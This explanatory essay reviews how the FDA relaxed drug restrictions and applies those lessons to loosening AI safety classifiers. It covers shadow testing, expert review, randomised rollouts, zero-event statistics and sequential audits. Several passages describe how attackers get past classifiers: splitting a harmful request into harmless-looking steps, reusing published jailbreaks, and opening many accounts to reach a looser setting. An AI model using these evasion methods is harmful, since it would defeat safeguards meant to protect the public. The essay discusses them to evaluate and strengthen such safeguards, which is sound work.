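Individual cases give a better idea of why the FDA loosens a restriction.

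| Medicine | Restriction | When the FDA lifted it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varenicline | Boxed warning, 2009 | 2016 | A randomised trial with about 8,000 smokers |
| Rosiglitazone | Restricted access, 2010 | Mostly in 2013, fully in 2015 | A second look at an existing trial |
| Clozapine | Blood-test registry, 1989 | 2025 | Medical records, including those of patients tested less often than the rules required |
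| CAR-T cell therapies | Specially certified hospitals, from 2017 | 2025 | Clinical experience and stable reports of side effects |

### Varenicline: a trial ordered together with the warning

Varenicline, sold as Chantix, helps people stop smoking. After it went on sale, the FDA received reports of users becoming hostile, depressed or suicidal. Such reports are hard to interpret because giving up nicotine can itself worsen people's moods, and mental illness is more common among smokers than non-smokers. In 2009, the FDA added a boxed warning and required the manufacturer, Pfizer, to help run a large trial to find out whether the drug was responsible.

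The trial, called EAGLES, randomly assigned 8,058 smokers in 16 countries to varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting what. About half the patients had a history of mental illness. All the patients were assigned 12 weeks of treatment, and researchers followed them for another 12.

The FDA (2016) published these results:

| | Varenicline | Bupropion | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
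|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant psychiatric side effects, no history of mental illness | 3.1% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Significant psychiatric side effects, history of mental illness | 12.2% | 11.8% | 9.8% | 9.5% |
| Stayed off cigarettes from week 9 to week 24, no history | 25% | 19% | 18% | 11% |
| Stayed off cigarettes from week 9 to week 24, history | 18% | 14% | 13% | 8% |

The trial was very reassuring for people without a history of mental illness, but it left some doubt about those with one. Among patients with such a history, side effects were 2.7 percentage points more common with varenicline than with placebo. With about 1,000 patients in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to five points. Most of these side effects were not serious, though. For every 1,000 such patients, the results imply that varenicline would lead to about 27 more having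 significant side effects and about 100 more staying off cigarettes. Given how many people smoking kills, that benefit outweighs the added side effects.

The expert committee was still divided, with ten members voting to remove the boxed warning, four to modify it and five to keep it, according to The Hospitalist's *FDA panel gives nod to removing boxed warning on varenicline*. Some members distrusted the trial because an FDA reviewer had found many of Pfizer's reports on individual side effects "unusually uninformative", and Pfizer had excluded two sites with unreliable data. The trial also covered only people whose mental illness was stable, so it provided little evidence about those in crisis.

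In 2014, before these results were available, the committees had recommended keeping the warning. The FDA removed it in December 2016 but kept a description of the side effects elsewhere on the label. The process took seven years, but when the FDA imposed the warning, it had already identified the right question to study, and someone was required to answer it.

### Rosiglitazone: looking again at old data

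Rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug sold as Avandia, earned its maker GlaxoSmithKline $3.2 billion in 2006. In 2007, a combined analysis of many trials found a 43% higher risk of heart attack in people who took it, according to BioCentury's *Avandia rosiglitazone regulatory update*. In 2010, the FDA limited the drug to people who were already taking it or whose blood sugar other drugs couldn't control.

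The best evidence in the drug's favour was a trial called RECORD, which had compared it with two older diabetes drugs. Critics distrusted RECORD because patients and doctors had known who was taking which drug, and this could have influenced how they reported heart problems. The FDA made GlaxoSmithKline pay for an independent team at Duke University to reassess every death, heart attack and stroke using the trial's records.

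The new team's results closely matched the original ones. The combined rate of heart attack, stroke and death from heart disease or an unknown cause was 0.95 times as high with rosiglitazone as with the older drugs, compared with 0.93 in the original analysis. MDedge reported that 20 of 26 expert advisers voted in June 2013 to modify or remove the restrictions. The FDA removed most of them that November and ended the programme in December 2015, saying it was no longer necessary (FDA, 2015).

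This evidence was weaker than the evidence on varenicline. The Duke team could correct misjudged cases, but the trial was over, so it couldn't add patients or hide from them which drug they were taking. It counted 68 heart attacks with rosiglitazone and 60 with the older drugs. The rate was 13% higher with rosiglitazone, with a plausible range from 20% lower to 59% higher. That range includes the 43% increase that had caused the alarm, so RECORD didn't rule out the danger, and the FDA acknowledged that some uncertainty remained.

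Researchers at Yale later obtained data on individual patients from 33 trials and found a 33% higher risk of a combined outcome that included heart attacks, heart failure and death, according to AJMC, a medical news site. Doctors already knew that the drug could cause heart failure, so the result doesn't prove that the FDA was wrong about heart attacks. But it shows that more detailed data can reopen a question after a regulator has acted on it.

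Lifting the restrictions had little practical effect. By 2013, only a few thousand Americans were taking rosiglitazone, AJMC reported, and doctors had other drugs to prescribe. The FDA's reasoning in 2015, that it had found no new safety problems, is also less persuasive because so few patients were unlikely to reveal one.

### Clozapine: a registry that nobody fully enforced

Clozapine is the only drug the FDA has approved for schizophrenia that other drugs fail to control. It can also cause severe neutropenia, a loss of the white blood cells that fight infection. Eight patients in Finland died of it in the 1970s. When the FDA approved clozapine in 1989, it required patients to have regular blood tests, and pharmacists could supply the drug only if the results were acceptable. In the final version of these rules, patients needed a test every week for six months, every two weeks for the next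 six months, and then every month for as long as they took the drug.

For years, many doctors and families argued that the registry kept people from a treatment they needed. About 148,000 Americans received clozapine from outpatient pharmacies in 2023, but the FDA estimated that between 814,000 and 1.2 million had the kind of schizophrenia it treats. The registry was only one reason for this gap, because clozapine has other serious side effects and many patients struggle to see a psychiatrist.

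In 2015, the FDA merged six manufacturers' clozapine registries into a single safety program (a REMS), which worked so badly that the FDA chose not to enforce all of the program's rules. The FDA (2024) corrected its earlier figure and reported that 64,208 patients had received clozapine through exceptions without meeting every condition.

Because enforcement failed, the FDA could study a large group of patients who were tested less often than required, which a working restriction rarely allows. The FDA's review, *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024), examined about 20 years of medical records. New patients had a median of two or three blood tests a month, depending on the study, when the label called for about four. At most 10% of courses of treatment followed the schedule perfectly, yet the studies found very few deaths from neutropenia.

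The FDA concluded that the clozapine registry was adding little protection. Doctors knew much more about the risk than they had in 1989, and most would presumably keep testing their patients without a pharmacist checking. Healio (2024) reported that the expert committees voted 14 to 1 that the reporting rules were unnecessary, and 14 to 1 that the training rules were. The FDA did not conclude that clozapine had become less dangerous. In a study of military veterans, 0.4% of patients developed severe neutropenia within a year, compared with 1.3% on the 1989 label, but the FDA thought the lower figure might not apply to everyone.

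The registry ended on 13 June 2025, almost 36 years after approval. The FDA (2025) kept the boxed warning and still recommends the same schedule of blood tests.

The FDA might have relaxed blood testing sooner if it had done so only for long-term patients. According to *The time has come for revising the rules of clozapine blood monitoring*, a statement by European experts, 84% of severe cases occur in the first 18 weeks. *Clozapine-Associated Neutropenia among People on Clozapine in Japan* found only two severe cases in more than 11,000 patient-years after the second year of treatment. The rate falls partly because patients who react badly stop taking the drug early, but the risk is still low for someone who has taken it safely for a decade. European regulators reduced testing after the first year of treatment. The FDA stopped enforcing any of the tests but continued to recommend all of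 them, including monthly tests for life.

There is still little evidence on the results. *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026) used the health records of about 200,000 American adults. The rate of new clozapine prescriptions rose from 9.9 to 15.0 per 10,000 patient-months after the FDA announced the change. But the average number of new patients fell from 154 to 140 a month, because the number of people in the database who could have started the drug fell by roughly 40%. The rate may have risen because doctors became more willing to prescribe clozapine, or partly because the people who dropped out of the records were unlikely to start it. The study did not measure neutropenia, so it can't show whether patients came to more harm.

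### CAR-T therapies: experience with a known danger

CAR-T therapy treats some blood cancers by altering a patient's own immune cells to attack the cancer. The treatment can make the immune system overreact, causing high fever, organ failure or confusion. When the FDA approved the first of these therapies in 2017, it allowed only specially certified hospitals and clinics to provide them, and required those sites to keep tocilizumab, which treats the reaction, on site.

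The American Society for Transplantation and Cellular Therapy (ASTCT), which represents doctors in the field, campaigned against the programme. In June 2023, it brought together more than 70 clinicians, regulators, manufacturers and others to discuss whether existing safety systems were enough (ASTCT, 2025, *FDA Eliminate REMS for BCMA- and CD19-Directed Autologous CAR T Cell Immunotherapies*). Two years later, the FDA ended the programme for all six therapies it then covered (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA eliminates REMS for approved CAR-T therapies*).

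The FDA (2025) explained that hospitals had learned to recognise and treat the reactions, and that reports of them had remained stable. It also cut the time patients had to stay near a hospital from four weeks to two, and the time they had to avoid driving from eight weeks to two.

Data on one of the six therapies support the two-week limit. *FDA Removes REMS Programs* (Ryan, 2025) reports that, among patients who had the immune reaction, 98% in clinical trials and 97% in ordinary care had it within 15 days of treatment. Of the 22 later cases, 14 were of the mildest grade and only one was known to be severe. The timing may differ for the other therapies, so these data alone wouldn't justify the same limit for all six.

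The FDA kept its rules on dangers it still knew little about. The therapies may cause new cancers years after treatment, and manufacturers must still follow patients for 15 years. By contrast, the immune reaction usually appears within days, so eight years was enough time to study it.

### Natalizumab: access that produced evidence

A restriction can also allow the sale of a product that would otherwise be banned. Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, reduces relapses in multiple sclerosis. The FDA approved it in November 2004, but its makers withdrew it three months later because some trial patients had developed PML, a brain infection that often kills or disables. There were three cases in all, and two of those patients died.

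Many people with multiple sclerosis wanted the drug back and were willing to take the risk. In June 2006, the FDA let it return under a programme that registered every American patient, prescriber, pharmacy and infusion centre. Doctors had to check patients for signs of PML before each infusion and report on them regularly.

Researchers could learn who was most at risk once the drug was back in use. In 2012, Gary Bloomgren and colleagues combined data from postmarket reports, clinical studies and a Swedish registry. They counted 212 cases of PML among 99,571 patients worldwide, or about 2.1 per 1,000. The risk was at most 0.09 per 1,000 for patients without antibodies to the virus that causes PML. It was about 11 per 1,000, more than 100 times as high, for patients who had the antibodies, had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system and had used natalizumab for more than two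 years.

The average risk had turned out to be about twice the first estimate of one in 1,000, but doctors could now reassure some patients and warn others. The FDA kept the registry. Conditional access had worked well even though the restriction remained, because it replaced one crude estimate with a much better way to decide who should take the drug.

### Loosening only part of a programme

The FDA sometimes removes one condition and keeps the rest. Several drugs for high blood pressure in the lungs had caused birth defects in animals, so the FDA restricted them to prevent their use in pregnancy. It dropped those restrictions after data on women who had taken the drugs while pregnant showed no similar pattern of birth defects, according to the trade publication Pharma Now. One of the drugs, bosentan, can also damage the liver, and the FDA kept the conditions meant to prevent that. Doctors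 still must not prescribe these drugs in pregnancy, but the FDA no longer enforces that rule through the restrictions it dropped.

Thalidomide is now used to treat cancer, under strict controls because it causes birth defects. In November 2026, the FDA ordered changes to the programmes that enforce these controls for thalidomide and two related drugs. Some patients will be able to take pregnancy tests at home instead of at a clinic, and the programmes will drop certain patient surveys, according to OncLive's *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma* (2026). The FDA is looking for less burdensome ways to prevent the same harm, and there is no new evidence that thalidomide is safe in pregnancy.

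### Mifepristone, and whether the evidence decides

When the FDA approved mifepristone, a drug that ends early pregnancies, in 2000, it required patients to get the drug in person from a doctor. In 2016, it allowed other qualified clinicians to prescribe the drug and extended its approved use from seven weeks of pregnancy to ten. It suspended the in-person rule during the pandemic and permanently removed it in January 2023. Because Americans disagree about abortion, they also disagree about whether the FDA followed the evidence.

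Opponents of these changes argue that a clinician who sees the patient can date the pregnancy more reliably and detect a pregnancy outside the womb, which can be fatal. They also point out that in 2016 the FDA stopped requiring prescribers to report complications other than deaths, so it had less complete data when it made the later changes. Supporters reply that serious complications are rare, that studies have found them about as rare when patients get the drug by post, and that the FDA restricts mifepristone more than drugs with greater risks. Major medical associations want the FDA to remove the remaining conditions.

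At least one of those conditions, a form explaining the treatment that patients must sign, seems to achieve little. In a randomised trial, patients who had read and signed the form knew no more about the treatment than those who hadn't yet seen it, according to RAPS's *Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection*. This doesn't settle the argument about seeing a clinician, since a visit serves different purposes from a form.

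The complaint about reporting applies well beyond abortion, because a regulator that collects less data when it relaxes a restriction will find it harder to tell whether relaxing it was a mistake. The FDA could still use insurance records and published studies, but it gave up one source of information when it changed the rules.

Restrictions may also return. According to *Overton FDA Nomination Withdrawn* (Halpern, 2026), the FDA is due to finish a new safety review of mifepristone by March 2027 and could bring back in-person prescribing. Each side will probably call the decision political if it loses, so a fairer test is whether the FDA would make the same decision, on the same data, about an uncontroversial drug.

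### What drugs have that AI safeguards lack

The FDA could gather 20 years of evidence about clozapine because a tablet sold in 2025 contained the same compound as one sold in 1989. The varenicline trial took seven years from order to decision, whereas Anthropic released three versions of Fable in six months. Some evidence still carries over from one model to the next, especially if the company keeps the same classifier.

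Drug researchers could also count the harm. A blood test detects neutropenia, so each case can be tied to a patient and a date of diagnosis, and pharmacy records show how many other people took the drug. An AI company can count its users' requests, but it seldom finds out what they did with the answers. Someone who gets useful help with a weapon may act years later or not at all, and investigators may never connect the attack with the model. For very rare disasters, the count would probably be zero with or without the restriction.

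Regulators, rather than sellers, also decide whether to relax a drug restriction. Pfizer paid for much of the varenicline trial and wanted the warning removed, but FDA staff analysed the data themselves and publicly criticised Pfizer's reports. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, no outside body had to approve the change, and none could require Anthropic to show how many harmful requests the new version missed. Regulators don't earn money from each extra user, though they have faults of their own, including the fear of blame that may have kept clozapine's registry going for so long.

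Finally, the law specifies what the FDA has to find and when manufacturers must report. These rules give people who want a change a standard to argue from, though they don't guarantee a quick decision, as the experience of clozapine patients shows. A biologist whose questions Fable blocks can complain to Anthropic, but Anthropic has no legal duty to review the block or explain why it remains.

AI companies could copy some of these arrangements, for example by keeping a classifier unchanged for longer or letting an outside body decide when to loosen it. The most important difference would remain, which is that people look for ways around a classifier, while neutropenia does not adapt to avoid detection by a blood test.

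If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, the thousandth patient faces about the same risk as the first. If one jailbreak attempt in 1,000 gets past a classifier, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can then reuse or publish the method, and nearly every later attempt with it will work until the company fixes the weakness. The failure rate measured before the attack is therefore a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

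Attackers can also learn from the relaxation itself. If a company announces that its model will now answer questions about a certain kind of software flaw, attackers can rewrite their requests to look like those questions. The outside testers who broke Fable 5.1's safeguards did something similar when they split attacks into steps that each looked defensive. By contrast, the virus that causes PML did not change its behaviour when doctors found out which patients were most at risk.

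Opioid painkillers are a closer medical parallel, because some users set out to defeat the controls. In 2010, the maker of OxyContin changed the pill so that it was harder to crush and inject. Misuse of OxyContin fell, but many users switched to heroin. Counting only OxyContin injuries would have missed much of the harm, just as an AI company that monitors only its own model would miss an attacker who switched to a different one.

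AI companies have an advantage over the FDA. They can test a looser classifier on stored requests without sending anyone the answers, whereas drug researchers have to give people a drug to find out whether it harms them.

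## How to learn whether a restriction can be lifted while it is in force

A company that tests a looser classifier on stored requests learns which ones the classifier would let through, but not what users would have done with the answers. If Fable 5 refuses a question about growing a virus, nobody finds out whether the answer would have been used to make a vaccine or a weapon. The restriction therefore blocks much of the evidence that would show whether it is still needed.

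Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which uses bail as its main example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him, and released defendants are not a random sample.

This problem makes a stricter rule easier to test than a looser one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted to know whether software could improve its decisions on small loans. When a loan officer had approved a loan that the software would have refused, D'Amour could look up whether the borrower repaid. But when the officer had refused a loan that the software would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. An AI company similarly has no outcome to check for any request it is considering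 unblocking.

Lakkaraju and colleagues partly get around this by using the fact that some judges are stricter than others. Suppose one judge releases 90% of defendants and another releases 70%. An algorithm can pick more of the first judge's released defendants to detain, until only 70% remain free. Researchers then compare the share of this group who failed to appear in court with the share among those the second judge released. These outcomes are all known because everyone in both groups was actually released. But the method can't test a rule looser than the most lenient judge's, and it only works if the judges see similar cases. It also can't be used when a launch restriction applies to everyone, because no one is under a looser rule to provide the comparison.

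Even without seeing the outcomes of blocked requests, a company can work out how wrong it might be about a looser rule. D'Amour shows that, in the simplest case, the width of the range of possible results for a new rule is proportional to the share of cases that the old rule blocks and the new one would allow. If a looser classifier would unblock 17% of requests, anything from none to all of that 17% could be harmful. If it would unblock only 1%, the range is 17 times narrower. This is a reason to loosen restrictions in small steps, whatever the blocked requests contain.

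### Running the looser classifier silently

A company can run a new classifier on live traffic while the old one still makes every decision, and record where the two disagree. Engineers call this shadow deployment. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports such a test of a new two-stage classifier, which flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. The earlier figure came from a previous study, so differences in traffic may explain part of the gap.

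A silent test gives a good measure of how many fewer requests would be blocked. It also identifies the requests that matter most for the decision, which are those on which the two classifiers disagree. In the earlier example of a million biology queries, the launch classifier blocked 20% of harmless queries and its lax replacement blocked 3%. If the replacement blocked nothing that the launch classifier allowed, the two would disagree on about 170,000 queries, 19 of them harmful. The company would know which queries to examine, but the test wouldn't identify the harmful ones among them.

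The restriction also changes the traffic. Biologists who gave up on Fable 5 in June stopped sending the questions that a looser classifier would have to handle. The strict classifier also cuts conversations short. If it blocks the first step of an attack split into ten harmless-looking pieces, the other nine may never arrive, so the test can't show whether the silent classifier would have missed them.

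### Asking experts about blocked requests

Experts can read a random sample of the disputed requests and judge which were dangerous. Random sampling matters because most of the requests users complain about are harmless.

But a modest sample will usually miss rare dangers. If reviewers read 1,000 of the 170,000 disputed queries, they have an 89% chance of seeing none of the 19 harmful ones, which would make the lax classifier look perfect. They would do better to focus on the queries that the strict classifier scored as most suspicious. If 15 of the 19 were among the 5,000 highest-scoring queries, reading 1,000 of those would give a 96% chance of finding at least one. The reviewers should still read some low-scoring queries, since a well-disguised harmful request might be among them.

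A company can have the model answer a blocked request privately and ask experts to grade the result. Experts are better at judging how much the answer would help an attacker than at judging who sent the request. They see the same words as the classifier, so they can't reliably tell a vaccine researcher from someone pretending to be one. Their grades therefore give better evidence about the harm *H* in the earlier inequality than about *p*, the chance that the request is harmful.

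*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using experts' judgements in place of missing outcomes where the experts consistently agree. It argues that standard corrections for biased samples often fail to make up for the missing outcomes, even if the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. Those corrections typically give extra weight to observed cases that resemble the missing ones, but if a classifier blocks every virology question, there are no such cases.

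Agreement is only useful if it comes from expertise. Radiologists who agree about a scan have usually learned from thousands of patients whose diagnosis later became clear. Biological attacks are so rare that biologists who agree a question is too dangerous to answer have had far less chance to find out when they are wrong.

Reviewing a sample of requests can also find errors that a review of the rules would miss. The comments Anthropic sought from experts before its August update could reveal a badly defined category, but only a classifier's decisions on actual requests would show whether it misapplies a well-written rule.

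### Evidence from trusted users and other models

Trusted access provides something like the lenient judge, since vetted users get answers from Mythos that Anthropic blocks in Fable.

Requests from vetted users are useful because most of them are probably harmless. If the company runs the public classifier on the traffic of vetted vaccine laboratories without blocking anything, nearly everything the classifier flags is a false positive, and the company learns how badly the public restriction would obstruct professional work. It learns much less about danger, because it chose these users for their trustworthiness, and a year without an incident may mean only that the vetting worked. To compare looser and stricter safeguards fairly, the company would have to choose at random who gets the looser ones, which would defeat the purpose of vetting.

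Looser access can also fail if someone steals or resells an account. In its 2025 safeguards plan, Anthropic described paying outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for leaked passwords and jailbreaks. Like OpenAI's monitoring of forums after GPT-2, this approach mostly detects people who advertise that they have them.

Even without the missing outcomes, evaluators can compare a model with others to judge what an attacker would gain from it. In June, Anthropic proposed a scale that rates a jailbreak on four measures: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The bypass that Amazon's researchers reported would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same.

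Such a comparison covers only the tasks that somebody tries. It also has to test the other model with the safeguards an attacker would face, since a model that could help but refuses is not a real alternative. And if one company unblocks a task because a rival's model does it, and the rival then unblocks a slightly more dangerous task for the same reason, both can end up with much looser restrictions without anyone having measured the harm.

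### Attacking the safeguard, and trying it on some users

Testers can supply the attacks that ordinary traffic lacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports over 1,700 hours of attempts to break its classifier. No attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. That is good evidence against a universal jailbreak, but an attack that worked on seven of the eight questions would not have counted as a success, even though someone building a weapon may need only one answer.

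A company deciding whether to loosen a restriction should give the same testers equal time with the strict and loose versions, in random order because testers improve with practice. The difference between the two results is more informative than either result alone, which depends heavily on who the testers are. New people can also keep looking for jailbreaks after launch. In June, Anthropic announced a programme through which outside researchers could report cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5.

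The last option is to give the looser setting to a small, randomly chosen group of users. D'Amour uses a result by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues to explain why this is so informative. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, so about the same share of requests should be harmful in each, even if no one can identify all the harmful ones.

Suppose each group sends 100,000 requests. The strict setting blocks 10,000 and the loose one blocks 1,000. Among the requests that got through, the company later finds 5 cases of abuse in the strict group and 12 in the loose one. This implies that the strict setting stopped about 7 more cases of abuse and blocked about 8,993 more harmless requests. The company can estimate this without examining any blocked requests, whereas a silent test can only give a range. But chance could explain a difference between counts as small as 5 and 12, so a real trial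 would have to be much larger.

The calculation assumes that the company can detect abuse among the requests it allows, and that one user's setting doesn't affect another's results. Attackers violate the second assumption. If 1% of accounts get the looser setting, someone who opens 300 accounts has a 95% chance of getting at least one, and can share whatever it reveals. Random trials are therefore suitable for questions about blood tests or ordinary software bugs, where the company can tolerate a few misses, but they are a poor way to find out whether it is safe to explain how to make a virus more contagious.

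### What zero harms can prove

Suppose a company loosens a restriction and sees no harm in *n* uses. If each use independently has the same chance *p* of causing harm, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest *p* still reasonably compatible with the record. That *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients with no deaths or complications. After 100 such operations, a surgeon can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 3%.

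After 1,000,000 uses without harm, the upper limit on the risk of harm per use is three in a million. If people use the model for such tasks a billion times a year, that limit allows for up to 3,000 harmful uses a year. If each of those could kill thousands of people, the record is not nearly good enough. To show that the risk is below one in ten billion, the company would need 30 billion uses without harm, and collecting them would expose the public to the risk.

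The rule fails in other ways too:

- Harm may go unnoticed. If the company would detect only one harmful use in ten, the limit rises from three in a million to 30 in a million.
- Most uses are not tests of the safeguard. If only 100 of the million uses were attempts to do harm, the record shows only that an attempt succeeds less than about 3% of the time.
- Attempts are not independent, since attackers copy methods that work.

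The rule can also mislead when people compare safeguards. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing its upper limits with ordinary estimates. Suppose an old classifier missed 5 of 1,000 harmful examples, a rate of 0.5%, and a new one missed none of 300, which gives an upper limit of 1%. The new classifier looks twice as bad because its 1% is a worst case while the old one's 0.5% is a best guess, but it may well be better. The paper also points out that multiplying several worst cases together makes the result more pessimistic than the 95% level suggests.

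### Checking the results more than once

A company that wants to loosen a restriction will probably look at its test results every week, but a conventional test's 5% error rate holds only if the company looks once, at a time chosen in advance. If it tests after each of five equal batches of data and stops at the first favourable result, the chance of a false conclusion rises to about 14%. If it keeps checking indefinitely, it is certain to get a misleading result eventually, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

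A test that remains valid however often someone checks the results works like a series of bets. The company starts with one imaginary dollar and bets against the claim that its classifier is unsafe. The odds are set so that the company can't expect to make money if the claim is true. In that case, the chance that its dollar ever grows to $20 is at most 5%, no matter when the company stops the test. Statisticians call the running total an e-process.

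Suppose the claim is that the classifier misses at least 2% of harmful requests, and the company bets that the true rate is 0.5%. Each harmful test request that the classifier catches multiplies the company's money by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015. Each miss multiplies it by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25. After 198 catches in a row, a starting $1 has grown to more than $20, and the company can reject the claim. One miss cancels the gains from about 91 catches. A conventional test with a fixed end would need about 150 catches in a row, so being able to check at any time requires roughly 50 more examples here.

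Zhou and colleagues extend this method to auditors who choose each test in light of the last one, as people looking for jailbreaks do. The auditor tests both the claim that the system performs well enough for every reasonably large group of inputs and the claim that the auditor's own search will eventually find a group where it doesn't. Evidence against the first claim means the system has a weakness, and evidence against the second means it has passed this particular audit. In their experiments, the method sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations.

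Passing such an audit demonstrates robustness only if the auditor would eventually have found any weakness that existed, so a weak auditor can apply the statistics correctly and still prove very little. The guarantee also covers only groups of inputs above a chosen size. It can therefore miss a jailbreak that depends on one bizarre phrasing among billions of possible prompts, even though an attacker who knows the phrasing can use it every time.

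### Twin-engine aircraft far from airports

Since the 1970s, aviation regulators have relaxed in steps a limit on how far twin-engine airliners may fly from a suitable airport, using evidence they could collect while the limit was in force. The limit exists because, if one engine fails, the pilots have to reach an airport on the other. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) measures the distance in flying time on one engine. FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) traces the restriction to 1936, when operators of aircraft with two piston engines had to show that there were landing fields at least every 100 miles along the route. A 60-minute limit followed in 1953.

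The rules for flying further are called ETOPS. Their main measure is the in-flight shutdown rate, which is how often an engine stops during a flight. FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) gives the history of the rules and the experience each airline needed, and FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* gives the current shutdown limits.

| Maximum time from an airport | First permitted | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Experience the airline needed |
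|---|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 1977, in the Caribbean | No separate limit | No minimum |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 | 12 months with that aircraft and engine |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | 12 months at 120 minutes |
| More than 180 minutes | 2000 in the North Pacific (207 minutes), more widely from 2007 | 0.01 | Approval for 180 minutes |

The limits on engine shutdowns became stricter as the permitted distances from an airport grew. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, the second engine has about a one in 10,000 chance of stopping during a two-hour diversion. At 0.02, the chance over three hours is about six in 100,000. The first failure is also 60% less likely. If engines fail independently, the chance of losing both on a flight of a given length falls by about three quarters, even though the aircraft may fly 50% further from an airport.

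The FAA avoided the selective labels problem because engines running near airports provide evidence about engines running over the ocean. It counts shutdowns across the whole world fleet of an aircraft and engine type, including aircraft that never fly the longer routes. It normally wants at least 250,000 engine-hours. Even that much data leaves the rate uncertain, because a fleet at the 0.02 limit would have only about five shutdowns in that time, which is compatible with a true rate more than twice the limit. The manufacturer must therefore also investigate what caused the shutdowns and, where it can, show how to prevent those causes from recurring.

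An AI company would need a similar event that is fairly common, does little damage and predicts something worse. Minor jailbreaks that reach only the safety margin might qualify. The company could measure how many hours testers need to find one, and loosen the restriction only when that number rises. But nobody has shown that the rate of minor jailbreaks predicts the rate of serious ones. The connection between losing one engine and losing two is much simpler, at least when the engines fail for separate reasons.

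A single cause can stop both of an aircraft's engines. In August 2001, a twin-engine airliner leaked fuel over the Atlantic, unnoticed by its crew, then lost power and had to glide to an airport. Engine shutdown rates would not have predicted this. The FAA's 2007 rules require newly designed ETOPS aircraft to warn the crew while they still have enough fuel to divert, and the agency says it never based approvals on engine reliability alone. AI safeguards can also share a weakness, because the same disguised request may get past both the main model and its classifier.

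The shutdown rate is also noisy for small fleets. The FAA gives the example of an airline with 100 twin-engine aircraft, each flying ten hours a day. It could have seven shutdowns in a year and stay below the limit of 0.01. An airline with ten such aircraft would exceed the limit after one shutdown and stay above it for a year. The FAA therefore doesn't withdraw an airline's approval because of the rate alone, but investigates whether the shutdowns have a common cause. A company with a few dozen trusted-access customers would have the same difficulty interpreting a single incident.

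When Boeing developed the 777, the FAA also created a route to ETOPS approval for new aircraft that lacked the usual service experience. The manufacturer must show that it has corrected the relevant faults of its earlier aircraft, and must fly the new one on maximum-length diversions, including some on one engine. AI companies replace their models far more often than Boeing replaces its aircraft. They could similarly test each new model against every attack that worked on its predecessors, though this would not reveal attacks that only the new model makes possible.

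The prospect of longer routes gave manufacturers a reason to improve their engines. Before 1985, the FAA thought 0.02 was the best rate the industry could achieve. By 2007, rates had fallen to 0.01 or lower, and the FAA gave much of the credit to the ETOPS requirements. The agency was judging its own programme, but its explanation is plausible because more direct routes could save airlines time and fuel.

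### Turning thresholds into expected harm

Aviation regulators can count the engine failures that might lead to a crash. AI companies mostly set their safety thresholds by describing what a model can do, such as automating attacks on well-defended computers. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose converting such descriptions into expected harm, so that outsiders can compare companies. For each kind of attack, they multiply three quantities:

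expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

One way to estimate the harm a model adds is to subtract the harm that would happen without AI from the harm expected with it, add up the results, and adjust the total for how the company releases the model. Public access through the company's servers counts as 1, and more restricted access counts as less than 1. In principle, this could show how far a company can relax a restriction before the expected harm exceeds an agreed limit.

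One estimate is that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion of cybercrime a year. California law uses a figure of $1 billion to define a catastrophic AI incident. To keep the yearly increase below that, access restrictions would have to cut attackers' effective use of the model to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access.

The 1.5% target is much less certain than it looks. It depends on an estimate that cybercrime already costs the world $500 billion a year, which has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. That range alone means the target could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 7%. Anterola and colleagues chose the other inputs themselves, including the number of extra attacks and the effect of each kind of access, and describe them as illustrative.

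They also leave out the benefits of AI for defenders. About 73% of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing and simple malware, and defensive AI may work best against these. If it prevented three quarters of that harm, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. Any of these totals is also hard to compare with the legal figure of $1 billion, which refers to a single incident, because the estimate adds up a year of mostly small crimes.

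The paper's most confident conclusion is that public access would exceed $1 billion, which holds across the whole range of estimates for existing cybercrime. Whether trusted access would stay below that amount depends on the assumed inputs. The calculation shows what a company should measure before loosening the restriction, such as how often impostors pass its identity checks, how often jailbreaks succeed and how often criminals take over legitimate accounts. The company can test some of these while the restriction is in force.

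Anterola and colleagues also propose a simpler trigger for stricter safeguards that doesn't depend on the dollar estimates. A model would set it off by completing all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. They require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run isn't enough. But with the interval they chose, a single success always meets that condition, however many attempts are made.

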